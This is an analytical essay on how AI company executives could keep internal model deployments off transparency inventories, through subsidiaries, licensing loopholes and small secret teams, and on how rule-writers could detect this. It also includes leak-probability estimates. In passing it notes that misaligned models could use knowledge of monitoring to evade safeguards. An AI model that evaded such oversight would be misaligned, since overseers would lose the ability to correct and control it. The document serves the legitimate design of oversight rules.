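# How AI company executives could evade internal transparency rules, and how the evasion could be detected

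## What internal transparency rules would require and why an executive might evade them

An internal transparency rule requires an AI developer to tell its own staff which models it runs inside the company, for what purposes and under what instructions. Fuller versions of the proposal would also tell staff who uses each model and how much computing power that use takes. The aim is to make it hard for a few people at the top of a company to use its most capable systems for their own ends. California, New York and the European Union have all adopted reporting duties that touch on internal use, but the reports go to officials rather than employees. Executives would be best placed to break a rule that served employees, because they run the company and decide what goes into its records.

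### Models, instructions and internal deployment

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough processors can run the model. Running a model to produce outputs is called inference, and the specialised chips that do most of this work are called accelerators. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far fewer examples, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator places before the user's request, such as what role the model should play or whose orders take priority. It doesn't change the weights, but the same weights can produce quite different behaviour under different system prompts. A rule that required disclosure of model names but not system prompts would therefore omit information needed to understand how the models behave.

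Developers train the public versions of their models to refuse some requests, such as help with a cyberattack. Inside the company, they often use helpful-only models, variants trained to comply with any request, because a model that does not refuse is more useful to researchers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that internal users may also be able to rewrite system prompts and behavioural guidelines, and that an internal model may have access to private code, permission to launch training runs and connections to other AI systems.

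They define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately depart from that definition and count any model that does privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the model too. If a rule covered only models that nobody outside the developer can use, an executive could easily answer that the model in question is the public one with different instructions.

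In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that both companies hold unreleased models "far more powerful" than those they have released. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. However, the companies' own disclosures also suggest that their internal models are ahead of their public ones. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI revealed in September that an unreleased model stronger than Astra, its public flagship, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

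Anthropic's case is more modest. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a company report on an unreleased system that staff used "heavily" for coding and data generation. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though not a jump like the one between two of its models earlier that year. The gap between internal and public models therefore seems to vary a lot from one model to the next. It could also become permanent, since Mills found people at both companies debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and keep them for internal use. Outsiders would then have no public version to help them estimate what the private one can do.

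### The argument for telling staff

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue for this kind of transparency in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power over a state. A coup is the extreme form of misuse, but most of the reasoning also applies to lesser forms.

Until now, anyone who wanted to do something large and illegitimate has needed help from many people, who could refuse, stall or tell others. A model that can do the work of skilled staff removes this check. With such a model, an executive can run a hacking campaign or produce a plan for dismantling a legal constraint without having to find a hundred specialists willing to take part.

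The second step is exclusive access to such a model, which would give a few people capabilities that nobody else has and perhaps nobody else knows about. In April 2025, Forethought described access as fairly broad, with employees using helpful-only models and the public receiving restricted versions some months later, but expected this to change. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to limit access even among their own employees. Those limits may not bind a chief executive, who could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use on grounds such as personal productivity or reducing legal liability. Senior people also influence how the company divides its computing power and can send more of it to their own projects. Once models do most AI research themselves, the company may no longer employ the researchers who now need access to powerful systems for their daily work.

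The proposed remedy is to share information widely enough that someone notices a problem. Companies would disclose what their models can do, including models they use only internally, and who is using AI systems, for what and with how much computing power. They would also share their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Where secrecy prevents full publication, Forethought proposes still giving the information to several trusted groups, among them officials, legislators, expert bodies and "a significant number of employees" of the company. Employees know what normal work looks like, so they will notice sooner than a regulator when a project's stated purpose makes no technical sense.

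A determined leader could abolish the rule, as Forethought concedes. It replies that abolishing the rule would harm other powerful people, who can resist, and that many potential abusers are probably opportunists who would act only if they happened to get easy access. Both replies seem right, but neither addresses an executive who leaves the rule in place and keeps one deployment out of the records, which is easier than abolishing the rule and provokes no resistance.

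A second weakness is that informed employees are a check only while the company needs them. If automation goes as far as the argument supposes, staff who could once have stopped a project by walking out will have less leverage. Forethought therefore wants employees to keep their influence over AI development even after they can be replaced, but a duty to inform them does not ensure that. The information would have to reach people who can act on it, inside or outside the company.

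### What the law requires in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its main duties on large developers of the most advanced models. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must review their assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the statute never defines "extensively".

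Very few people read the summaries. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, published in mid-2026, found that a single AI Science Advisor at the Office of Emergency Services reviews them, and that the law sets no minimum for what they must contain. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but negotiators dropped the requirement because companies opposed it. The California State Assembly's list of amendments includes a change on risk assessments for internally used models and a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final text of *SB 53* lets companies submit the reports confidentially and exempts them from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but according to Kwon and Casper,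 nobody has a way to verify that a summary matches what happens inside the company.

SB 53's wording may also leave off-books deployments unreported. These are internal deployments left out of the records that a transparency rule requires. The law requires developers to report summaries of their risk assessments, so if nobody assesses a model, there is nothing to summarise, although the omission may breach the developer's own published framework. Even a completed summary covers catastrophic risk and need not list the model's uses, so it might omit an executive's use of a model to plan a private political campaign, which may create no risk of the kind the statute covers.

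New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 but not in effect until 2027, has almost identical provisions on internal use, with quarterly summaries going to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers will also have to register with the department every two years, which will help the state identify which companies to watch but not which models they run. Transformer notes that the department will be able to issue regulations, so New York could eventually specify what a summary must contain. The federal government has done less. Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) described the federal transparency requirement in April as "zero".

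The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI binds the companies that sign it. Its Measure 7.1 comes closest to requiring companies to say what a model is for. A developer's Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The reports go to regulators, but a company only has to write one when it places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper find that regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. They see a way around this limitation. A recital of the EU's AI Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and "own use" can count as putting it into service. The boundaries of these provisions remain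 untested.

Under the internal-use provisions in California, New York and the EU Code, companies send information to a public authority but don't have to show employees what they sent. Employees in California can read the published framework, as anyone can, but it describes procedures, not deployments. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but that helps only those who already know of one. A right for staff to know what their company runs internally is therefore still a proposal, and its details are undecided, including how to stop the company's leaders from evading it.

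### The executive as adversary

The adversary here is an executive who controls budgets, access rights and the organisation chart, whereas security planning at most companies assumes an outsider or a junior employee with a grudge. Such an executive can buy processors and describe the expense in bland terms, authorise someone to use a model's weights, and grant exceptions to monitoring. Control of the organisation chart may matter most, because it lets the executive decide who compiles the records, who reviews them and whose career depends on not asking questions. Forethought ranks senior executives as the most significant threat because they may already hold the permissions they need or may demand them.

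The executive's power also has limits, or there would be no need to evade the rules. It is reasonable to assume that the executive cannot alter records that outsiders hold, break sound encryption, or count on silence from the thousands of employees who are not part of the plan. Most of those employees are honest and would object if they understood what was happening.

None of Forethought, Kwon and Casper, Transformer or Mills reports a confirmed case of an AI executive hiding a deployment to gain power. Forethought treats this as a future danger that depends on models much more capable than those of early 2025. The 2026 incidents that Transformer describes involved misbehavior by models, not executives. Some employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit before safety, which is a serious but different charge. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence in either direction,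 since a successful concealment would produce no report. Without such cases, claims about how such an executive would behave rest on incentives and opportunity.

A rule also has to allow legitimate secrecy. Knowledge of a coming training run is valuable to competitors. Details of how a company monitors its models could help an intruder, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, could use the same details to evade the safeguards. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that, for reasons like these, California lets developers redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

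An executive bent on misuse would cite security and trade secrets just as an honest one would, and might even be right that the project involves both, so the stated reason does not show which one is honest. A better test is what happens to the record. Legitimate secrecy restricts who can read an entry, while evasion removes or falsifies the entry, so that even someone entitled to read everything learns nothing about the project. Under legitimate secrecy, most staff might see a line that gives a sensitive project's computing power and review date but not its purpose, while someone who does not answer to the project's sponsor reads the full version. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar compromises for disclosure outside the company, such as delayed publication, high-level summaries and fuller accounts to third parties under confidentiality agreements.

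Carelessness can look like deliberate evasion from the outside. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models" that it does not intend to release. Kwon and Casper observe that one assessed system may lead to several variants, and that a model can gradually go from experiment to everyday tool without anyone deciding to deploy it. In a company that works this way, some entries will be missing by accident. A detection method can find a missing entry, but finding out why it is missing takes an investigation. If a rule treated every forgotten experiment as deliberate evasion, the researchers it depends on would soon stop cooperating.

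### What an off-books deployment needs

However an executive goes about it, a hidden deployment needs four things: weights, processors, people, and a legal or budgetary home.

The weights of a hidden model are more likely to be a copy or fine-tuned variant of a model the company already has than the result of a new training run, because training a frontier model from scratch takes a large part of a company's computing power and is very hard to hide. Somebody must then have had access to the original. The processors running the hidden model must be housed somewhere, and they draw electricity and are unavailable for other work. People are needed to set the system up, keep it running and act on what it produces, and any of them could talk. Better models will reduce the number of people needed, but not yet to zero. Finally, some organisation has to own or rent the machines, sign the contracts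 and pay the salaries. If that is the developer, the costs appear under some heading in its budget, and if it is another company, someone can trace its relationship with the developer.

Rule-writers can design rules around these needs. An executive may be able to disguise any one of them, but the deployment fails if even one is missing, and different departments usually hold the relevant records.

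An imaginary company with 5,000 staff and 100,000 accelerators illustrates the scale of the problem. Its transparency rule requires a deployment inventory that all staff can read. The inventory must list every model variant in use, with its owner, purpose, instructions, users and computing power. One executive uses ten helpers and 500 accelerators to run a helpful-only model that is not in the inventory.

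The helpers are 0.2% of the staff, and the project's processors are 0.5% of the company's total. Over a 30-day month, the hidden project uses 360,000 of the company's 72 million accelerator-hours (one accelerator-hour is one processor running for one hour). Several proposed disclosures would not reveal a project this small. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report the average monthly share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, but a difference of half a percentage point would be lost in rounding.

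In return, the executive can get a great deal of work done. Suppose that one copy of the model occupies eight accelerators and can handle twenty tasks at a time, though the real figures vary widely with the model and the work. Then 500 accelerators could hold 62 copies, working on 1,240 tasks at once, day and night. That is more than a hundred tasks for each human helper, so the executive can manage with ten people where a comparable scheme would once have needed hundreds. The ten people still draw salaries, and the accelerators still run up an electricity bill. Those costs have to appear in somebody's accounts, though not necessarily the developer's.

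## Moving the work to subsidiaries, affiliates and partners

An executive could move those costs out of the developer's accounts by creating another company. Suppose the imaginary developer sets up a wholly owned subsidiary, transfers the ten helpers to its payroll, leases it the 500 accelerators and licenses it a copy of the helpful-only model. The developer no longer runs the hidden model, so on a literal reading of the rule it has nothing to enter in the deployment inventory, and the executive has not deleted or falsified anything there.

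This works because company law treats each company as a separate legal person, with its own property, contracts and duties, even when one company owns all of another. *Shared Enterprise Liability and Alter Ego Liability In California Law*, a guide by the law firm Epps Coulson, calls this separation a legal fiction that courts preserve only while it matches reality. According to Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025), US courts deciding whether to disregard the separation consider, among other things, whether the company and its owner mixed their funds, skipped formalities such as board meetings, or had identical offices and staff. A careful executive can try to preserve the separation by giving the subsidiary its own bank account, board and office. Such cases also tend to arise after the harm, when someone seeks compensation, whereas a transparency rule has to work before anyone knows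 there is something to sue over. The rule's own definitions therefore have to cover the subsidiary.

### Who counts as the developer

No internal transparency rule exists yet, but its drafters would probably borrow from existing laws. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

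SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through intermediaries, so the imaginary subsidiary is an affiliate. The law uses the term only to decide whether a developer is large. A developer owes the fuller duties if it "together with its affiliates" had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich group from escaping the threshold by placing its training in a company with no income, but it puts no duty on the affiliates.

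The subsidiary has trained nothing, so it is not a developer. Fine-tuning the model might not make the subsidiary one either. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total computing power, but it defines the developer by the computing power that "the person has used". Suppose the original run took 2 × 10^26 operations and the subsidiary's fine-tuning took 10^23. The resulting model is well over the threshold of 10^26, but the subsidiary has used only a thousandth of that amount. A regulator could argue that the subsidiary has trained a frontier model, but the wording seems to favor the subsidiary.

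A regulator would have a stronger argument in New York. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats the definitions in California's SB 53 and adds a definition of "person" that includes a joint venture and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Illinois passed a similar law in 2026, and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same words. A parent and a subsidiary running one project together look a lot like a group acting in concert, so either state might treat them as a single developer. No court has ruled on this, because the main duties in both states begin in 2027 or later.

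Researchers define internal deployment by reference to a looser term, the "developing organization" (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025; Kwon and Casper). In ordinary speech, an organisation can be a whole corporate group, while a legal person usually cannot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that most definitions of "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Courts may therefore be able to read the rules broadly, but a rule-writer who wants subsidiaries covered should include them explicitly.

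### Third parties, internal use and "own use"

The executive's plan has a weakness because these laws cover both deployment and internal use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". If the subsidiary is a third party, licensing it a new model is a deployment, and the developer must publish a transparency report. Otherwise, the subsidiary's work looks like internal use, and any assessment of catastrophic risk from that work belongs in the summaries the developer sends to state officials. To escape both duties, the executive has to treat the subsidiary as a third party under the internal-use rule but not under the deployment rule.

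Neither law defines "third party" or "internal use", so an executive may be able to give a subsidiary access to a model without disclosing it. The definition of "deploy" excludes access given to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and the Illinois text also excludes access given mainly for research. A subsidiary with a research contract could fit that exception. Kwon and Casper also note that developers set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure, and a helpful-only variant of a released model might not meet them. Even a full and accurate transparency report could reveal nothing about the subsidiary, because it describes the model's intended uses and general restrictions without naming recipients.

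Article 3(11) of the EU AI Act, which covers systems supplied "for own use", is similarly ambiguous. If the parent and subsidiary are one enterprise, the hidden model is arguably in own use. If they are separate, the parent has supplied a model to another company, which looks even more like something the Act regulates. But the Act's scope article mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. The recital that closes this gap concerns a provider that builds its model into a system, so it fits less well when the subsidiary builds the system. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that commercial AI development should not qualify, but an executive could still call the subsidiary a research laboratory and leave the authorities to dispute it.

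The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, defines deployment as releasing a system, or giving access to it, "outside the custody of the developer", according to Kwon and Casper. A copy on the subsidiary's own machines has left the developer's custody. If the copy is instead on leased machines in the developer's data centre, it is arguably still in the developer's custody, in which case the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply.

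Kwon and Casper described the state laws as they stood in January 2026. New York's governor has since signed the final RAISE Act, on 27 March, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The scope gaps remain, because the final text still does not define "extensive" internal use and still covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. But in addition to filing every two years, a developer must now renew its disclosure statement when a model's ownership changes or when the reported information materially changes.

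The other change is in Illinois, where large developers will need an annual independent audit, starting in 2028 at the earliest, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in the California and New York laws. The Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls. The engrossed text mentions the developer's employees and contractors in connection with those controls but does not mention affiliates, so an auditor who read it literally could check the contractors without asking about a subsidiary.

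### What the 5,000 employees would see

In the imaginary company, 4,990 people still work for the developer after the move. Their inventory looks the same, but it is now arguably correct. The developer can record the 360,000 accelerator-hours that the hidden project uses each month as a lease to a customer.

Extending the rule to the subsidiary as a separate company would change very little. The subsidiary would have to tell its own staff what models it runs, but its staff are the ten helpers, who already know. The people who might object work for the parent. A rule therefore has to specify both whose deployments go on the inventory and whose employees can read it. If it only requires each company to report to its own staff, every company in a group can comply without informing anyone new.

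New York's disclosure statement would not fill the gap, because its required contents do not include subsidiaries. A privately held developer must name only those who own 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. Selling the model would require a new statement, but licensing it to a subsidiary probably would not, since the parent would still own it. The state office that administers the law can prescribe further contents, so even without new legislation it could require a list of affiliates that hold frontier weights.

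California's SB 53 offers some protection here. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". An executive who approves the licence can say that the transfer was authorised. But if the framework names the people who must approve transfers and the executive bypasses them, the developer has broken its own framework, and California can penalise it. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that described its internal risks while concealing the subsidiary might breach that prohibition if the hidden work created a catastrophic risk.

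The penalties are small compared with the cost of the project. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, the hidden model uses $720,000 of computing power a month. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would cover about six weeks of that. New York can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, while the processors cost roughly $24,000 a day. For other violations, New York's maximum rises to $3 million after the first. The RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another entity was responsible for a harm, and a subsidiary with its own board would be an obvious candidate.

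Staff who move to the subsidiary may lose some legal protection too. SB 53 bans frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A helper at the subsidiary may neither work for a frontier developer nor have that responsibility. An accountant at the parent who notices the odd lease works for a frontier developer, but probably doesn't have that responsibility. California's general whistleblower law still applies to employees outside SB 53's definition. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have protected contractors, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted version protects only employees.

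### Extending the rule to controlled companies

The simplest fix is to extend the duties to affiliates, using the existing definition. A developer would keep one inventory covering itself and every company that it controls, that controls it, or that shares a controller with it, and staff throughout the group could read it. An executive would then gain nothing by moving work to a wholly owned subsidiary. Adding a chain of holding companies wouldn't help either, because the definition covers indirect control. The developer could still hide the details of sensitive entries from most readers, as it could within a single company.

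SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not define "control". A fixed ownership threshold would be easy to apply, but executives could evade it by keeping a stake just below the threshold. New York's disclosure statement has a similar weakness. A publicly traded developer has to list only those who own 50% or more of it, so it can leave out an investor with 49%, even if nobody else owns enough to outvote that investor. A better test would presume control above a certain share and, below it, consider who can appoint the managers, fund the work or decide what the model does. This test would be less predictable and lawyers would dispute how it applies, but an executive could not avoid it just by selling 2% of the shares.

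Joint ventures are harder to cover. If two partners each hold half of a venture and either can block a decision, neither may control it, and the venture could end up on nobody's inventory. Under New York's definition of "person", a venture that trains a frontier model is itself a developer, but one that only receives a model is not. The rule could treat a jointly controlled company as belonging to each partner that supplies it with weights. The same deployment would then appear on two inventories, and an auditor could compare the entries.

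A company that an executive owns personally may not be under common control with the developer, however closely the two cooperate. A chief executive may run the developer from day to day without legally controlling it, because the board can dismiss her. To cover her private company, the definition would have to include any business that a senior executive or director of the developer controls, and even then it would miss a company owned by a friend.

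### Duties that follow the weights

A rule can apply to whoever has the model, rather than depend on who owns the company. The original RAISE Act did this in a limited way. In the New York State Senate's text of that bill, a person who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, became the responsible developer, provided the seller kept none of those rights. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced the old definition of a responsible developer, which depended on computing power, with one based on revenue. That change also removed the sentence on transfers.

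That sentence would not have applied to the subsidiary anyway. The developer would license the model to the subsidiary and keep the right to resell it, so responsibility would stay with the developer even though it no longer runs the model. The sentence's purpose was to ensure that a model still had a responsible owner after a company sold it outright.

A transparency rule needs to attach a duty to every copy of a model's weights. The developer would record each transfer of weights outside its own systems, naming the recipient and the purpose. The licence would require the recipient to report its uses to the developer's inventory and to impose the same condition on anyone it passed the weights to. The rule would apply regardless of ownership, covering subsidiaries, joint ventures, contractors and executives' private companies.

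The duty also has to cover modified versions of the model, or a recipient could escape it with a little fine-tuning. The California Legislature's vetoed 2024 bill, *SB 1047*, applied its restrictions on a developer's use to a "covered model or covered model derivative". A California State Assembly analysis notes that a model made by fine-tuning could become a covered model, but only above a set amount of computing power. Such a threshold makes sense for expensive safety duties, but a register that used one would leave out the variants that matter here, since removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than training it did.

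A reporting duty attached to recorded transfers leaves two gaps. First, the subsidiary may not need its own copy of the weights, because it can send requests to a model that the developer hosts. The rule should therefore also cover remote access to any model or variant that the public cannot use. Second, if someone copies the weights without recording the transfer, the recipient has no licence and nobody asks it to report. An executive trying to evade the rule would avoid honest recipients, because they would notice the missing paperwork.

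### A clause against avoidance

However carefully the drafters define control and transfer, an executive with good legal advice can look for an arrangement that fits neither definition. Under a general anti-avoidance clause, a regulator must look past an arrangement's legal form if its purpose is to defeat the rule. SB 53 has a weaker provision, which requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". This helps a court choose between plausible readings, but it may not persuade a court to impose a duty on a company that the definitions leave out.

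An explicit clause could require a developer to list a deployment in its inventory if the developer or its executives supplied the weights, processors or staff, and a main purpose of the arrangement was to avoid reporting it. The clause closely fits the imaginary company, but the motive would be hard to prove. Companies also create subsidiaries to limit liability, to hire in another country or to work with a partner that wants confidentiality. The clause would work least well against an executive who had planned the paperwork, because the files would contain one of these reasons and no mention of the inventory.

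The clause would work better if it started from effects. If the developer provided most of what a deployment needs and the deployment isn't listed in any inventory, the clause could presume avoidance unless the developer shows otherwise. SB 53 already shifts the burden of proof this way in retaliation cases. Once an employee shows that protected reporting contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. This approach would also suit unlisted deployments, because the developer has the contracts and board papers that could show an innocent reason.

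An anti-avoidance clause is useful after an employee, auditor or creditor has discovered the arrangement, because it prevents the executive from defending it by saying that every step was legal. The clause does not help regulators discover the arrangement. Kwon and Casper describe the general problem as circular, because regulators need information to establish that a law covers a company but often cannot demand that information until they have established it. Regulators face this problem when they don't know a subsidiary exists. The clause therefore works best as a supplement to rules on control and transfers, which produce records that somebody can check.

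### Minority partners and ordinary customers

Broad scope creates problems. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says "affiliates" in SB 53 may include major investors. This matters little while the term is used only to add up revenue. If it also determined who must open their records, a large investor in an AI developer might have to show its own AI projects to the developer's staff, even projects that use a competitor's models. A minority partner may be responsible for a venture's compliance without having the power to enforce it. If any form of access to a model triggered the duties, a hospital or law firm that used a commercial model would have to explain its work to its supplier's employees.

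Most of this burden comes from basing duties on a company's relationship to the developer, when the concern is the model. If duties followed the model instead, an affiliate would report only its uses of the developer's frontier models, and the investor's other projects would stay private. A minority partner could have a smaller duty to tell the developer that it holds the weights and to seek reporting terms in its contract with the venture. The developer would still have to record that it supplied the weights. If the partner refused to describe its uses, the inventory would record the refusal, which is more informative than no entry.

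New York's negotiations produced a similar distinction. The governor's memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would have let a developer reporting an incident describe the limits of its knowledge if an "unaffiliated third party" had modified the model. The final incident-reporting section omits that wording. The distinction is still sound, because a developer cannot know everything that strangers do with its model but has much less excuse for not knowing what a company it controls does with it.

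The rule can fully exempt ordinary customers if it defines them by what they receive. A customer that uses a publicly available version under standard terms, with the usual refusals in place, has no special capability that it could be concealing. The exemption should end when a customer receives unreleased weights, a helpful-only variant or an exception from normal monitoring. An executive could still open an ordinary account and misuse the public model, but so could anyone else, and the developer's usual safeguards would apply.

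Transparency rules are harder to apply to work with government partners. California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, and New York's definition of "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies, so an executive might present a hidden project as government work. The California exception is narrow, since a contract with no terms on disclosure does not conflict with the law. A transparency rule could go further and require a record that the contract exists and of how much computing power it uses, even where its purpose must stay secret. It could also have a reviewer with security clearance confirm with the agency that the contract is real.

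A private company could still evade all of these checks if it had no visible tie to the developer and held an unrecorded copy of the weights. There would be no licence to inspect, and the rule may not name the company's owner. But the company would still need engineers who know how to run the model. If they came from the developer, their former colleagues may wonder why a group of people left for a company none of them will discuss.

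## Small trusted teams and how long they can keep a secret

Those former colleagues may not wonder for long, because AI companies already run projects that most of their staff can't discuss. A shadow team is a small group that does AI work for an executive without other staff knowing that it exists or what it is for. It can look like any other confidential project, and it doesn't need a separate company. At the imaginary developer, the ten helpers could stay at their desks, work under a code name, and be told to say nothing.

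### How AI companies restrict projects

Compartmentalisation means giving each employee only the information their work requires. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The report relied on several unnamed people close to the company. Under the policy, known as "information tenting", only people formally "read in" to a project can see its material or talk about it, and even senior staff may not know what their peers are doing, as City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* explains. City AM adds that the policy frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. OpenAI used it while developing its o1 model. Only designated team members worked on o1, according to Gülen's *OpenAI thinks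 it's being watched* (2025).

OpenAI had good reasons for this. A rival that learned how o1 worked could copy the method without paying for the failed experiments. Each person who knows a secret is also another person a spy could bribe or hack, and OpenAI says its security programme covers insider threats.

The reported trigger explains the policy less well. Gülen traces the changes to DeepSeek's release of a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese company, of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. But a rival can collect outputs through an ordinary account, so limiting what employees know does little to prevent distillation. The policy still made sense against other kinds of espionage, but most staff would have had no way to check how well the reason fitted the restriction.

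Employees still learn a lot. Buck, who wrote *How useful is the information you get*, is an outside researcher who often talks to people at the companies. He guesses that a technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and someone like him doesn't. He thinks an insider's private information is worth about as much as learning two and a half months early what well-connected outsiders will hear anyway. Company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, but he is unsure of the figure and would like someone to survey the question properly.

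Buck mostly describes secrets that many employees need for their work. A hidden deployment might involve only ten people, so someone who knew most of what the chief executive knows could still be unaware of it. His post is better evidence of how much people talk. He says researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets, and that he gets good gossip about one company from friends at another. Yet by his count OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, so limiting who knows about a project can keep it secret for a while.

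### A simple model of leaks

Suppose that everyone who knows a secret has the same chance, p, of leaking it in any given year, and that one person's behaviour has no effect on anyone else's. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. For N people to stay silent for t years, this has to happen N × t times, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If each person has a 1% chance per year of leaking the secret, a team of ten has an 18% chance of a leak within two years, while a team of 500 has a chance of over 99.9%. The ten-person team's chance of a leak doesn't pass 50% until about seven years. An executive who needs that team to keep a secret for only six months faces a risk of about 5%.

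The 1% figure is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated p from real scandals to show that a faked Moon landing, for example, would have leaked long ago. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each scandal was exposed, then calculated the implied p for each person involved. The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which involved up to 30,000 people and was exposed after six years, gives a p of about 0.0004%. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis, gives almost the same figure. The FBI's flawed forensic work, which involved 500 people and was also exposed after six years, gives about 0.025%, sixty times higher but still far below 1%.

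Grimes deliberately chose numbers that favoured the conspirators. For the PRISM case, he counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. In the FBI case, only 28 agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If they were the only ones who knew, the same method gives a p of about 0.4%. Grimes also acknowledges a bias in the other direction, since his sample includes only secrets that eventually came to light.

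Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, gives a rough estimate of p for a technology company. About 300 of Google's 88,000 employees (0.35%) knew about the project before the press exposed it in August 2018, according to The Intercept (2019). Two sources told The Intercept (2018) that leaders often discussed it only in person and took no notes at high-level meetings. That report, from November 2018, dated the internal disputes back almost two years, so the secret probably lasted about a year and a half. Assuming again that the chance of a leak had reached 50% by then, p is about 0.15%. The true figure may be higher, since the group was probably smaller at the start.

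The table applies the simple formula to each of these values.

| Yearly chance that one person leaks | Ten people, two years | 500 people, two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (lowest estimate in Grimes) | 0.008% | 0.4% |
| 0.025% (highest estimate in Grimes) | 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.15% (rough estimate from Dragonfly) | 3% | 78% |
| 1% (assumed) | 18% | over 99.9% |

The estimates vary widely for large teams, but even the most pessimistic one gives ten people a more than 80% chance of keeping a secret for two years. People writing transparency rules therefore shouldn't count on a member of a small team to reveal its secret.

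Grimes used a slightly different formula. He calculated the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, and treated it as a yearly rate. Because that rate can't exceed 1, his formula gives a group of any size at least about a 14% chance of keeping a secret for two years. With p at 1%, the chance of a leak within two years is 17% for ten people, close to the simple model's result, but only 86% for 500.

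Grimes's *Correction* (2016) keeps that ceiling but fixes another error. The original equation worked only if the number of conspirators stayed constant. When the number fell, the equation could show the chance that the secret had already leaked going down over time, which is impossible. Readers were debating the flaw in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) within a week of the article's publication. The corrected equation adds up the risk over time as the group changes. The original paper's main conclusions stand because they assumed a group of constant size.

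The correction matters for shadow teams because they may grow or lose members. If each member has a 1% chance per year of revealing the secret, a team with ten members one year and thirty the next has a 33% risk of exposure over the two years, the same as one person keeping the secret for forty years. Dismissing people does not undo the risk the executive has already taken, and former members can still talk.

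### Why loyalists don't fit the model

An executive chooses helpers for their loyalty, so each helper should be less likely to leak than a typical employee. If each had a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, a team of ten would have only a 2% chance of a leak in two years.

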